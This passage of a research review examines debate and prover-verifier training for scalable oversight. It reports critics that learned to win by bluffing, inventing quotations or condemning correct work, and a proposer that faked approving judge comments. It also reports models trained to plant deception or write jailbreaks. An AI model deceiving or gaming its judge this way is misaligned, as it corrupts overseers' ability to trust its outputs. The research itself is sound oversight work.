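A generator can also be too strong. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had one model play both a "polluter" and a solver. The polluter took a correct chain of reasoning and corrupted one passage, about a tenth of the chain's length. The solver continued from the corrupted passage and had to reach the right answer. The solver received a reward of 1 if it succeeded, and the polluter received 1 if the solver failed. They used only problems that the model had solved in all four attempts, so a failure usually meant that the corruption had misled the solver.

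At first the solver almost never recovered, so nearly all its attempts earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from them. Li and colleagues solved this by showing the model the original and the corrupted passage side by side and asking it for a short repair. They then trained it to write the same repair when it saw only the corrupted passage.

They tested the result on MR-GSM8K, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a given solution and explain the mistake. These scores are for Qwen3-8B on problems it could reliably solve by itself.

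| Training | Errors located and explained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| Adversarial game only | 26.9% |
| Game plus repairs written by GPT-5 | 40.7% |
| Game plus the model's own repairs | 95.1% |

The three smaller models showed the same pattern. Most of the improvement therefore came from the repairs, and practice against an adversary added much less by itself. Li and colleagues say the model's own repairs worked better because they were close to what it would already write, so training had to change the model less.

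Debate training could borrow this method, because whoever plants a flaw also has the sound version of the argument. The trainer could show the critic both versions, have it write a critique, and then train it to produce that critique when it sees only the flawed version. This would be most useful when the critic has lost the ability to detect a kind of deception so completely that ordinary reinforcement can't restore it. Li and colleagues did not test whether such training helps a critic convince a judge.

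### Mixing in old failures

Replay takes examples from earlier in training and uses them again. Wang and colleagues, who trained one model both to write and to refuse jailbreaks, stored the cases it had handled badly and ranked them by

(1 − r) + c√(ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the model's latest score on the case, n is how often the program has replayed it, N is the number of cases in the pool and c is a constant. The first part favours cases that the model still gets wrong, and the second favours cases that it has rarely seen.

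Six kinds of attack succeeded against the Qwen version 1.3% to 3.0% of the time with replay, compared with 4.3% to 5.8% without it. With replay but no ranking rule, they succeeded 3.5% to 4.8% of the time, so most of the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right cases. Replay helped less on the Mistral version, where it lowered the average rate from 6.5% to 5.3% and the ranking made little difference.

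Neither part of the ranking rule depends on how long ago the model last saw a case, which is a weakness for this purpose. The program also removes cases that the critic has mastered. It would be safer to keep them and retest the critic on them on a schedule. At a forgetting rate of 2% per round, a critic loses about 18% of its skill in ten rounds and half in 34, so retesting every ten rounds would catch the loss fairly early.

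Arnesen and colleagues used a simpler form of replay in debate. They pooled the data from both iterations and trained again from the same starting model, which had learned to debate only by imitating existing transcripts. Chen and colleagues also did this in the successful version of round two. Restarting prevents forgetting from building up between rounds, because each new model learns old and new examples together. But it suits methods that collect a batch of games and then train on it, whereas in continuous reinforcement learning the developer would have to repeat the whole run.

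The critic also needs sound examples, whatever the source of the flawed ones. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with a model that receives criticism rather than giving it. This model, the prover, solves a mathematics problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points to the mistake without correcting it. If its answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The prover doesn't know which critic it faces and has to decide whether to revise. It earns a reward for ending with the right answer, and a larger one if it had that answer from the start.

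After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much better at judging whether a step of a solution was correct. On problems from MATH500, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.5%, and its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 64.4 to 71.4. The F1 score was 69.7 with only the misleading critic in the game and 68.9 with only the helpful one. The differences among these three F1 scores could be due to chance, because the test contained only a few hundred steps.

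The difference was clearer in a second test, in which the researchers asked the models to recheck their own answers to competition problems. The model trained with both critics gained 1.4 points, while the model trained with only the misleading critic lost 3.0. The researchers suggest that a prover trained with only one type of critic learns either to trust all criticism or to ignore it. Similarly, a debate critic trained only on flawed proposals would probably learn to object to everything.

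The opponent's strength mattered here as well. The first round didn't improve Llama's score on MATH500, but the second raised it from 49.0% to 51.7%. The researchers credit the gain to the misleading critic, which had become more convincing by then. The game had no separate judge, so it was not a debate, but the result fits that of Chen and colleagues, whose critic also learned little from a weak opponent.

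### Playing against old opponents

Unlike a stored argument, a stored proposer can write new arguments in its old style and answer the critic's objections. Learning from stored opponents has a long history in game theory and game-playing programs.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A critic trained this way would face proposers from the whole run, so it would still train against tricks that proposers stopped using long ago.

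But drawing opponents evenly from all checkpoints only delays the critic's loss of skill, because the share of deceptive proposals would keep shrinking. Suppose the first ten checkpoints deceive in 30% of their proposals and all later ones are honest. The critic would then see deception in 3% of proposals after 100 checkpoints and in 1% after 300. Under the illustrative rule, those shares would hold its skill at 0.43 and 0.20.

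Researchers at DeepMind and University College London introduced a more careful way to choose opponents in 2017, called policy-space response oracles. The method keeps a population of players, records how each does against every other, and calculates a mixture of them that would be hard to beat, such as an equilibrium. It then trains a new player against that mixture and adds it to the population. An old deceptive proposer can get a large weight in the mixture if critics still lose to it, even if many honest proposers have been added since.

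DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method. Its main players trained against current and past opponents, playing more often against those that beat them. It also reserved some matches for old opponents that a main player could no longer beat. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main players rather than to play well in general. The main players then had to learn to correct those weaknesses.

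A debate league would need its own exploiters, because old checkpoints can supply only tricks that have already been tried. The fresh deceptive proposers from the exploitability test could fill this role. The developer would have to keep some of them out of training, or the test would show only that the critic had learned to beat opponents it had trained against.

Choosing opponents is also harder in debate than in StarCraft. StarCraft has a clear winner, and a player that wins often is useful to train against, but a debate proposer may win often because it is usually right. The league should therefore favour proposers that win with false answers, which the developer can identify only on questions with known answers. Running the league would also take a lot of compute, since every member is a language model and each new one has to play many debates. None of these three methods was designed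 for debate, and their results in games with fixed rules are weak evidence of how a league would behave when the judge can be wrong.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real deception

A critic can learn to catch planted flaws without getting better at catching deception, for example by learning to recognise the style of whoever wrote them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the correct steps came from ordinary solutions and the wrong ones from the sneaky generator, so the critic could have used differences in style as a clue. It learned more than that, because it also scored better on errors by other models. But it caught fewer of the wrong steps in DeltaBench than before. It may have relied partly on style, though the longer reasoning in that set could also explain the drop.

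The remedy is to have the generator rewrite sound steps too, changing the wording but not the mathematics, so that its style no longer indicates whether a step is wrong.

There is some evidence that practice on flaws from one source carries over to flaws from another. Li and colleagues trained their models against their own corruptions and tested them on corruptions by GPT-5. Qwen3-8B recovered the right answer in 98.7% of cases, up from 14.7% before training. But both sets of corruptions replaced a short passage in a correct chain of reasoning. A flaw planted this way often clashes with the steps around it, whereas a deceptive proposer can choose its definitions early on to make a later false step seem natural.

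Assigned false answers come closer to this, because the proposer builds the whole argument around the false conclusion. But nobody knows in advance where the flaw is, so the trainer can reward the critic for recognising that the answer is wrong but needs a further check to tell whether the critic found the flaw. A sensible mix would use planted flaws to give the critic practice at locating errors, and assigned false answers to give it practice on complete deceptive arguments.

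A developer can also measure how well the critic's training generalizes by holding out one type of error. For example, it could train the critic on four of the five error types that Chen and colleagues used, then test it on the fifth. If the critic improves only on the four it practised, there is little reason to expect it to catch a kind of deception that nobody thought to include. Improvement on the fifth as well would be encouraging, but a proposer that adapts to the critic could still find a new type of error that the critic misses.

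### Whether the training teaches a model to deceive

Someone has to write the deceptive arguments, and if the proposer and critic share weights, training one to deceive also changes the other. Arnesen and colleagues' method directly rewards deceptive arguments. When a debater has to defend a false answer, the program compares two speeches for that answer and reinforces the more convincing one.

The jailbreak experiments show that the concern is realistic. The shared model of Wang and colleagues became very good at refusing harmful requests, but when prompted to attack, the same weights produced jailbreaks about as effective as those of the best specialised system in the comparison. Anyone who gave the model the attacker's role could still use that skill. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model would attack without being asked.

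The obvious precaution is to train the generator and the critic as separate models. Chen and colleagues did this, so a developer could deploy their critic and delete the generator. Separate models require more memory, and the critic may be weaker. When Wang and colleagues removed the shared model from their design, attacks on the Qwen version succeeded 4.9% to 7.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% to 3.0% with the shared model. Learning to attack may help a model defend itself. Chen and colleagues did not compare shared and separate weights, so it is unclear whether sharing weights also helps a model find flaws in arguments.

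A less demanding precaution is to train only the critic on deceptive proposals. If a frozen generator writes them and the program skips the proposer's update in those debates, the shared weights never receive a reward for deceiving. The critic could still learn something about how to deceive by studying these proposals, but this would encourage deception much less than rewarding it would. A frozen generator also falls behind as the critic improves, so the developer would have to replace it occasionally with one trained elsewhere.

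Li and colleagues offer some reassurance about side effects. Their model learned to both corrupt and repair reasoning with the same weights, yet it largely kept its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The version trained on repairs by GPT-5 lost more accuracy, so the source of the repairs may affect accuracy more than the adversarial role does. But a model can answer these questions correctly and still argue dishonestly to win a judge's verdict.

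A more relevant test would use two debate runs that differ only in whether the proposer practised deception. The developer would give both proposers the same new questions, assign them no side, and count how often each defends an answer it had privately recognised as wrong. If the count is higher for the proposer that practised deception, the developer should move the deceptive role to separate weights, even if this makes the critic somewhat weaker.

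## Rewarding real flaws rather than persuasion

Adding deceptive arguments to training preserves a critic's ability to detect deception only if finding the flaws in those arguments is its best way to earn reward. But a spurious critique that makes the judge reject a sound argument earns as much reward as a real one. If spurious critiques are easier to learn, a critic can lose this ability even while flawed proposals are still common.

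Two research groups have used reinforcement learning to train capable models in debates where the proposer chooses its own answer. The critic learned to write spurious critiques in both studies, but the judge's verdicts became much worse in one and stayed reliable in the other. Comparing the studies is the best way available to learn how to keep a critic's objections focused on real flaws.

### When persuasion pays better than detection

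Suppose the critic objects to every proposal. Let c be the share of proposals that are correct and s the share of flawed proposals in which the critic finds the flaw. The judge rejects a proposal with probability v if the critique names a real flaw and with probability u if the critique is spurious. The critic's average reward is then

u + (1 − c) × s × (v − u).

Raising s by one percentage point adds (1 − c) × (v − u) points to the reward, while raising u by one point adds 1 − (1 − c) × s points. The table shows both gains for an invented critic that finds 80% of flaws, with v at 90% and u at 20%.

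| Correct proposals | Gain from one more point of detection | Gain from one more point of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.175 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.035 | 0.96 |

When three quarters of proposals are correct, a point of persuasion is worth between four and five times as much as a point of detection. When 95% are correct, it is worth 27 times as much. These rewards therefore push the critic towards persuasion, and push harder as the proposer improves, whereas the rewards in the free-search game only failed to protect the critic's skill. A quota of deceptive proposals raises the relative value of detection by lowering c, but in this example persuasion is still worth more even when half of all proposals are flawed.

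Conceding also lowers the critic's reward. With c at 75%, the critic that always objects earns 0.34 on average. If it conceded every correct proposal and the judge then accepted them all, it would earn 0.19.

The formula leaves out how hard each skill is to learn, and persuasion may well be easier. Kenton and colleagues repeated some training runs with a fifth of the problems. A proposer rewarded for verified answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for a proposer rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. These runs had no critic, but a critic could presumably learn one style of objection and use it everywhere.

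Self-play training outside debate can have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that self-play against a judge without a reference answer fails structurally, because the training wrongly assumes that the judge's verdict on the answer it sees tracks correctness.

### A critic that condemned correct solutions

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with that of Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to debate the harder problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the same Qwen model as the debaters in others. In the short version of the protocol, called propose-critique-decide, the judge ruled after one proposal and one critique. The long version added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic.

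For comparison, they also trained one proposer without a critic and another with rewards for correct answers. Proposal accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate ended up between these two in accuracy, as they had hoped. With the stronger judge, the accuracy curves overlapped, probably because that judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly from the start.

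The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the long version, the weaker judge's agreement with the truth dropped steeply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge's agreement fell in the same way, but more slowly. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In the long version, it often began by agreeing that the proposal looked right, then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

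Wells and colleagues blame two features of the protocol: the critic gains only from rejection, with no incentive to be honest, and it has the last word. This diagnosis fits the transcripts, but the team did not test a version that changed either feature. They report results from one random seed, and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the run without a critic.

It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected so much correct work. What matters to the proposer is how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a flawed one. In the notation above, that difference is

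s × (v − u).

In the invented example, a correct answer starts with an advantage of 56 percentage points. If harsh critiques raise u to 80% and v to 95%, the judge rejects most proposals, correct or incorrect, but a correct answer still has a 12-point advantage. A model can learn from that difference if training compares several answers to the same problem. But the signal is weaker, and it disappears if spurious critiques become as persuasive as real ones or if the critic stops finding flaws.

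Wells and colleagues suggest that dishonest critiques may be acceptable to a developer who cares only about the quality of proposals. Accepting them is risky if the critic must also be able to detect deception, because a critic that condemns every proposal may have lost that ability without anyone noticing.

### How debate held up in the DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that score but soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one. They also trained the same proposer with the judge but no critic, and separately with rewards for verified answers.

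Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with verified rewards. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between relying on the judge alone and knowing the answers. The debate figure pools four runs, the figure without a critic pools three, and the figure with verified rewards comes from one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak than training without a critic, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

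The two-point difference matters less than how accuracy changed after its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's MCC, which measures how well verdicts match the truth, held steady for much longer. A developer without answer keys can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is very useful. Matches between nearby checkpoints suggested that the proposer stopped improving about 40% of the way through training.

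The critic had been preventing problems that appeared in the runs without one. In those runs, the proposer learned to write comments in its solution as if it were the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

One late solution concerned nine letters that a boss puts on a secretary's pile, with the newest always on top. At lunch, a colleague knows only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, counting the subsets of the first seven letters that might remain and assuming that letter 9 always comes next. It added approving comments from an imaginary critic and judge and called the problem an "easy win". The real judge accepted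 the answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon.

In debate, the proposer did not develop this habit, though it still took unjustified shortcuts. The critic learned both to find real gaps and to quibble. In one debate, the proposer derived a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic replied that, at this bound, the proposer's equation had only one real root, although the problem required three positive ones. The judge checked this claim and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

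That judge reasoned at length before voting. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it by removing that reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic won many votes by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Verdicts tracked the truth best when the proposer could write a rebuttal, less well with only a critique and worst without a critic. The proposer trained with a rebuttal under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained without a rebuttal under the normal judge.

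They also told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer again learned to ignore this instruction and reached roughly its usual accuracy, but the critic kept inventing errors. The judge kept believing the critic, and the verdicts were worse than with ordinary prompts, which a developer who tracked only the proposer's accuracy would have missed.

### Why the two studies came out differently

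| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Largely within the debaters' ability before training | More than a third unsolved before training |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Critic's private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens, or about 575 words | No stated limit |
| Visible critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words |
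| Critiques compared during training | From separate debates on one problem | Of one proposal |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the version with a rebuttal |

The limit on visible critiques is probably the most important difference. In early runs without one, Kenton and colleagues also found that the critic soon won on almost every problem, because its critiques grew much longer and the judge was biased towards long text. Accuracy collapsed in those runs. They now believe that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts them in some way.

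Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in most of the DeepMind debates. Speaking last may matter more when the critic speaks twice, because a critic that speaks only once can't pretend to agree and save its attack for later.

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. If debaters can already solve most of them, there are few real flaws to find, and the formula above implies that persuasion is then rewarded much more than detection. But Wells and colleagues also gave their debaters little room to reason, which must have caused extra mistakes, so fewer proposals may have been correct than the choice of problems suggests. The short reasoning limit would also have made it harder for the critic to find the flaws.

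How each program compared critiques may also have mattered, though neither group tested this. Kenton and colleagues compared several critiques of the same proposal, so a critic that named the real flaw could stand out. Wells and colleagues compared critics from eight separate debates on the same problem, each with its own proposal. A critic could then score above average just because its proposal was wrong. That noise makes it harder to learn which objection suits which proposal, but a harsh tone that works on every proposal is still easy to learn.

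So many things differed at once that the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Only the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge isolate a likely cause, and they suggest that the judge's own reasoning does much to prevent debaters from being rewarded for bluffing.

### Whether the critic has to be honest

Kenton and colleagues consider it acceptable for their critic to lie, as long as the proposer ends up giving correct answers. They plan to deploy only the proposer and use only its first answer, so the critic's role is to make the training signal accurate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

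This is a reasonable division of labour if real flaws support much stronger objections than invented ones. But a critic that becomes more convincing when it lies raises u in the formula for the proposer's advantage, s × (v − u), which reduces the proposer's incentive to be right. Kenton and colleagues concede that their critic fell short of the ideal lawyer. It wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws, which they regard as exploiting the judge.

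Giving a critic the lawyer's role also does little to keep it from getting worse at detecting deception, because a critic that can no longer find subtle flaws can still win some debates by sounding certain.

### Training a critic on the truth

When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train only the critic, it learned to classify solutions but was slow to learn to convince the frozen judge. In ordinary debate, the critic only has to argue that the proposer is wrong. In this experiment, it also had to convince the judge that correct solutions were right, which Kenton and colleagues think is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

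Noise in the votes could explain part of the slow progress. Suppose that a truthful critique raises the chance of a correct vote from 45% to 55%. With eight independent votes, the reward for a single critique varies by about 18 percentage points by chance, so the program would need about 25 truthful and 25 misleading critiques to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A critic rewarded for its own classification avoids this noise because an answer key gives the same result every time. A judge that makes up its mind before reading the critique would also slow progress, because even a perfect objection would earn little more than a poor one.

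These runs show that the model could learn to recognise wrong answers, but not that debate preserves this ability, because the critics learned from true labels and never went through debate training. They do suggest a use for questions whose answers the developer knows. Before writing its critique, the critic could privately state how likely the proposal is to be correct, and the developer could reward it for accuracy on those questions. Part of the training would then reward recognition even if the judge were gullible. No published debate run has tried this. It also wouldn't teach the critic to locate a flaw, and the developer would need planted flaws for that.

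### Critics that nobody trained to win

Elasky and colleagues tested untrained critics that were free to agree with the proposer. These critics usually erred by endorsing bad solutions, and seldom by inventing objections to good ones. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. The judge in the runs by Wells and colleagues changed in nearly the opposite way.

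The protocol doesn't deserve all the credit, because nobody rewarded these critics for anything, so they had no reason to move away from their original behaviour. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same kind of debate, objected that the setup was a grader with some scaffolding, not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and said they wanted to test both zero-sum rewards and mixed ones, under which the debaters' interests partly overlap.

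With mixed rewards, both debaters could earn reward by agreeing honestly, but they could also earn it by agreeing on a false answer that the judge will accept. Kenton and colleagues point out that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

Arcadia Alignment studied how much a critic gains from being selected to win, without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 questions, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the exchanges. The group then calculated what would happen if each player picked its most successful text from a sample of up to 20. Picking the best of several texts imitates training because both favour whatever wins.

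When the proposer optimised its solutions to programming problems without a critic, it won more often but was right less often. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Choosing the most successful of ten texts from the critic barely improved the proposer's accuracy further on average, though there were so few questions that small gains could have gone undetected.

On some programming problems, the selected critiques did better because they contained a counterexample. One proposer guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two outer points, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 but dismissed the match as a coincidence, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique put the correct value at 4, and the proposer's chance dropped to zero. The group presents this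 as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong for this network, but the correct value is 5. The first move reaches one outer point, and each later pair of moves has an even chance of reaching the other, which adds four moves on average.

The judge in that debate gave a one-word verdict without any reasoning. The verdict was right, but the judge could not have checked the number that apparently persuaded it. Rewards from such a judge would reinforce confident arithmetic whether or not it was correct.

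These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer, but published no figures for those runs. The amount of optimisation also differs greatly. Picking the best of 20 texts on one question exploits only weaknesses that the model's texts already happen to hit, while a long training run lets a proposer learn what a fixed critic misses and use it on every question. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough at first and fail later.

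### Limits on length

Kenton and colleagues asked the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted more reward the further it went over. All three limits prevented the collapse and gave similar peak accuracy. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The length penalty is the best-supported remedy because the same group saw training fail without it, although those earlier runs were preliminary.

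The word limit doesn't apply to private reasoning, so it constrains the critic only when it has to explain what it found. An objection such as "12 is not divisible by 24" fits in one line. But a deceptive proposer might define a term in the first paragraph and use it in another sense ten steps later, and showing this to a weak judge could take more than 150 words. Training would then reward the critic for short objections to simple flaws and give it little reward for explaining the subtle flaws that a deceptive proposer would choose.

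A developer could target the bad behaviour more directly by requiring the critic to quote the step it disputes. A program could then check that the quotation appears in the proposal, which would stop the critic from inventing one. The developer could also allow the critic a longer response if it includes a calculation that a program can run. No published work has tested either rule in debate training.

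### Balancing the two players

Kenton and colleagues published no comparison between their reduced learning rate and the normal one, so how much the reduction helped is unknown. A lower learning rate slows the critic's discovery of tricks, but if spurious critiques earn the most reward, it only delays them. It also slows the proposer's progress in mathematics. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly for this reason and partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

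Besides preventing interference between the two roles, separate weights would let the developer train the critic more slowly than the proposer, or pause the critic's training when it starts to win against correct proposals. Kenton and colleagues did not test this option. However, separate weights would leave the critic's incentives unchanged, including its reward for spurious critiques.

Averaging the judge's scores over several critiques may be a safeguard that takes fewer resources. In a follow-up analysis in the discussion of the Arcadia Alignment experiments, a contributor found that averaging over all the extra critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging of the same critiques had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. Averaging gives less weight to a single bluff that happens to persuade the judge, but also to the one critique in ten that finds a subtle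 flaw, so it is less suitable where deception is rare and hard to spot.

### Extra rounds and the last word

Letting the proposer answer the critique should reduce the reward for bluffing. In the DeepMind runs, a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak but not with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable. The rebuttals themselves were discouraging because the proposer learned to answer bluffs with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on mathematical details than it did without rebuttals.

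Experiments without training give mixed results on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the Arcadia Alignment experiments, a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles. On formal proofs, the proposer won more often with a rebuttal but was right less often, so it seems to have talked the judge out of valid objections. Giving the proposer the last word can stop the judge from accepting invalid objections, but it can also lead the judge to dismiss valid ones.

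Wells and colleagues propose that both sides submit their final statements at the same time. Elasky and colleagues already do this in every round after the first answer, but only in debates without training, so there is no evidence on whether it removes the incentive to hold back an attack. It may not do so on its own, because the other side still can't reply to a new objection that a critic saves for its final statement.

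*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former competitive debater's response to Wells and colleagues, contrasts their protocol with American policy debate. In policy debate, teams build their case in opening speeches, and the rules bar new arguments in the rebuttals that follow. A similar rule could make simultaneous final statements work better in debate training. The judge, or a separate model, would have to recognise and ignore new objections, which is probably easier than deciding whether they are right.

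### Penalties for spurious critiques

Wells and colleagues also suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, but they had not tested this when they published their results. The penalty has to be large enough to deter bluffing but not so large that it discourages the critic from raising honest doubts.

Suppose, as before, that a spurious critique wins 20% of the time and a real one 90%. A checker recognises half of all spurious critiques and mistakes one real critique in ten for a spurious one. With a penalty of 1 for each critique the checker labels spurious, a spurious critique earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average and a real one earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If staying silent earns nothing, the critic does best by objecting whenever it thinks its objection is more than 27% likely to be real. A penalty of 2 raises that threshold to 53%. The critic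 would then stay silent about a suspicious step that it thought was probably sound, and a skilled deceiver would try to make its false steps look probably sound.

It is harder to settle who decides that a critique is spurious. The proposer has an incentive to call every critique spurious. If the judge decides, it will tend to miss the spurious critiques that fooled it, so the penalty will fall mostly on those that would have lost anyway.

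On questions with known answers, the program can use an answer key to catch some false critiques. If a critic claims that a correct final answer is wrong, it would lose reward, however persuasive the critique. The developer should make questions with and without answer keys look alike, so that the critic can't safely bluff on those without them. An answer key doesn't show whether a critic that correctly rejects a false answer has named the real flaw, so some questions with known answers should also contain planted flaws with recorded positions.

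For questions without known answers, much depends on whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues measured how often the judge's correct verdicts rested on its own checking. In the three pairs where debate helped, that share was at least 91% with a critic present. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, it was between 67% and 82% without a critic and only 16% to 31% with one. A judge that stops checking when a critic objects rewards confident critics, and no change to the critic's prompt or word limit will fully make up for that.

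## Updating the judge between training rounds

If the judge is frozen, debaters can keep learning its mistakes throughout training. Updating the judge between training rounds can correct some of those mistakes, which reduces the reward for spurious critiques and makes finding real flaws relatively more rewarding. But each update changes what the debaters are training to do, and the developer needs trustworthy labels to train the judge.

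Kenton and colleagues treat their frozen judge as trusted and rely on the debate protocol to make its verdicts more accurate. They contrast this with Lang and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned the weak supervisor on data that strong debaters generated. A frozen judge also keeps rewards comparable over time. After an update, a critic may win less often because it is worse at finding flaws or because the judge is harder to bluff. To distinguish these cases, a developer who updates the judge should keep an old copy and have it judge a sample of new debates.

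### What freezing costs

The clearest evidence against freezing the judge comes from training without a critic, where a generator writes solutions and a verifier checks them. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier led to worse results on all five benchmarks. The generator kept improving, and the frozen verifier made more and more errors on its solutions. When training updated both, the verifier's error rate fell. *RL Tango* (2025) also argues that a fixed verifier limits how far the generator can improve and makes reward hacking more likely once the generator's output changes. A frozen debate judge may stay accurate for longer because a critic helps it.

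Updating can also make a judge easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied verifiers for mathematical answers and found that some fine-tuned ones scored higher on a fixed test but failed in long training runs, where the rewards they gave surged without the answers really improving. A higher score on old debates is therefore not enough reason for a developer to approve an updated judge.

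One compromise is to freeze the judge within each round and retrain it between rounds. Researchers have studied this mostly in prover-verifier games, which have no critic. The prover acts as the proposer, and the verifier has to find any flaws as well as give the verdict.

### Why the judge should choose its strategy first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games and showed that the order of play matters. The prover always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The verifier is rewarded only for being right.

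Suppose the answer to half of the questions is yes, and the prover must commit to a strategy first. If its messages are informative, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 99% when it is true and 1% when it is false. The prover's average loss is then about 2.3. If its messages contain no information, the verifier can do no better than giving "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by being uninformative. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

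Now suppose the verifier commits to its strategy first. It might accept the claim that a number isn't prime only if the prover names a factor other than 1 and the number itself. For 8,051, the prover can send 83. For a prime number, no message will work, so the prover gains nothing by bluffing. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the verifier accepts every true claim that comes with the right proof and no prover can make it accept a false one. The verifier has to choose its strategy before it sees the question, or it could just pick the right answer and ignore the proof.

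If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, good protocols are still equilibria, but so are useless ones. For example, a verifier that ignores every message and a prover that sends nonsense can be stuck, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

In one small experiment, the verifier could examine only part of a 10-by-10 image, and the prover gave it a location to check for a blue plus sign. Exact leader-and-follower training was impractical, so the researchers alternated ordinary updates to the prover and verifier. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, while one trained only with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. The tasks are tiny, but the comparison suggests that a judge also needs to train against deception.

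### Alternating rounds with a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and added 100,000 synthetic ones. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Each round had two phases.

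1. They trained a small verifier from its original weights to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, the solutions came from the original prover. In later rounds, they replaced some of these with solutions from the provers of all previous rounds, in equal shares. Each prover contributed as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, and the total number stayed the same.
2. They froze the verifier and trained a prover, also from its original weights, by reinforcement learning. A prompt told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones.

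The reward compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. When a sneaky prover's solution scored 0.8 above average, the prover received a reward of 0.8 if the solution was wrong and −0.8 if it was correct. The prover received −1 for any solution at or below the average.

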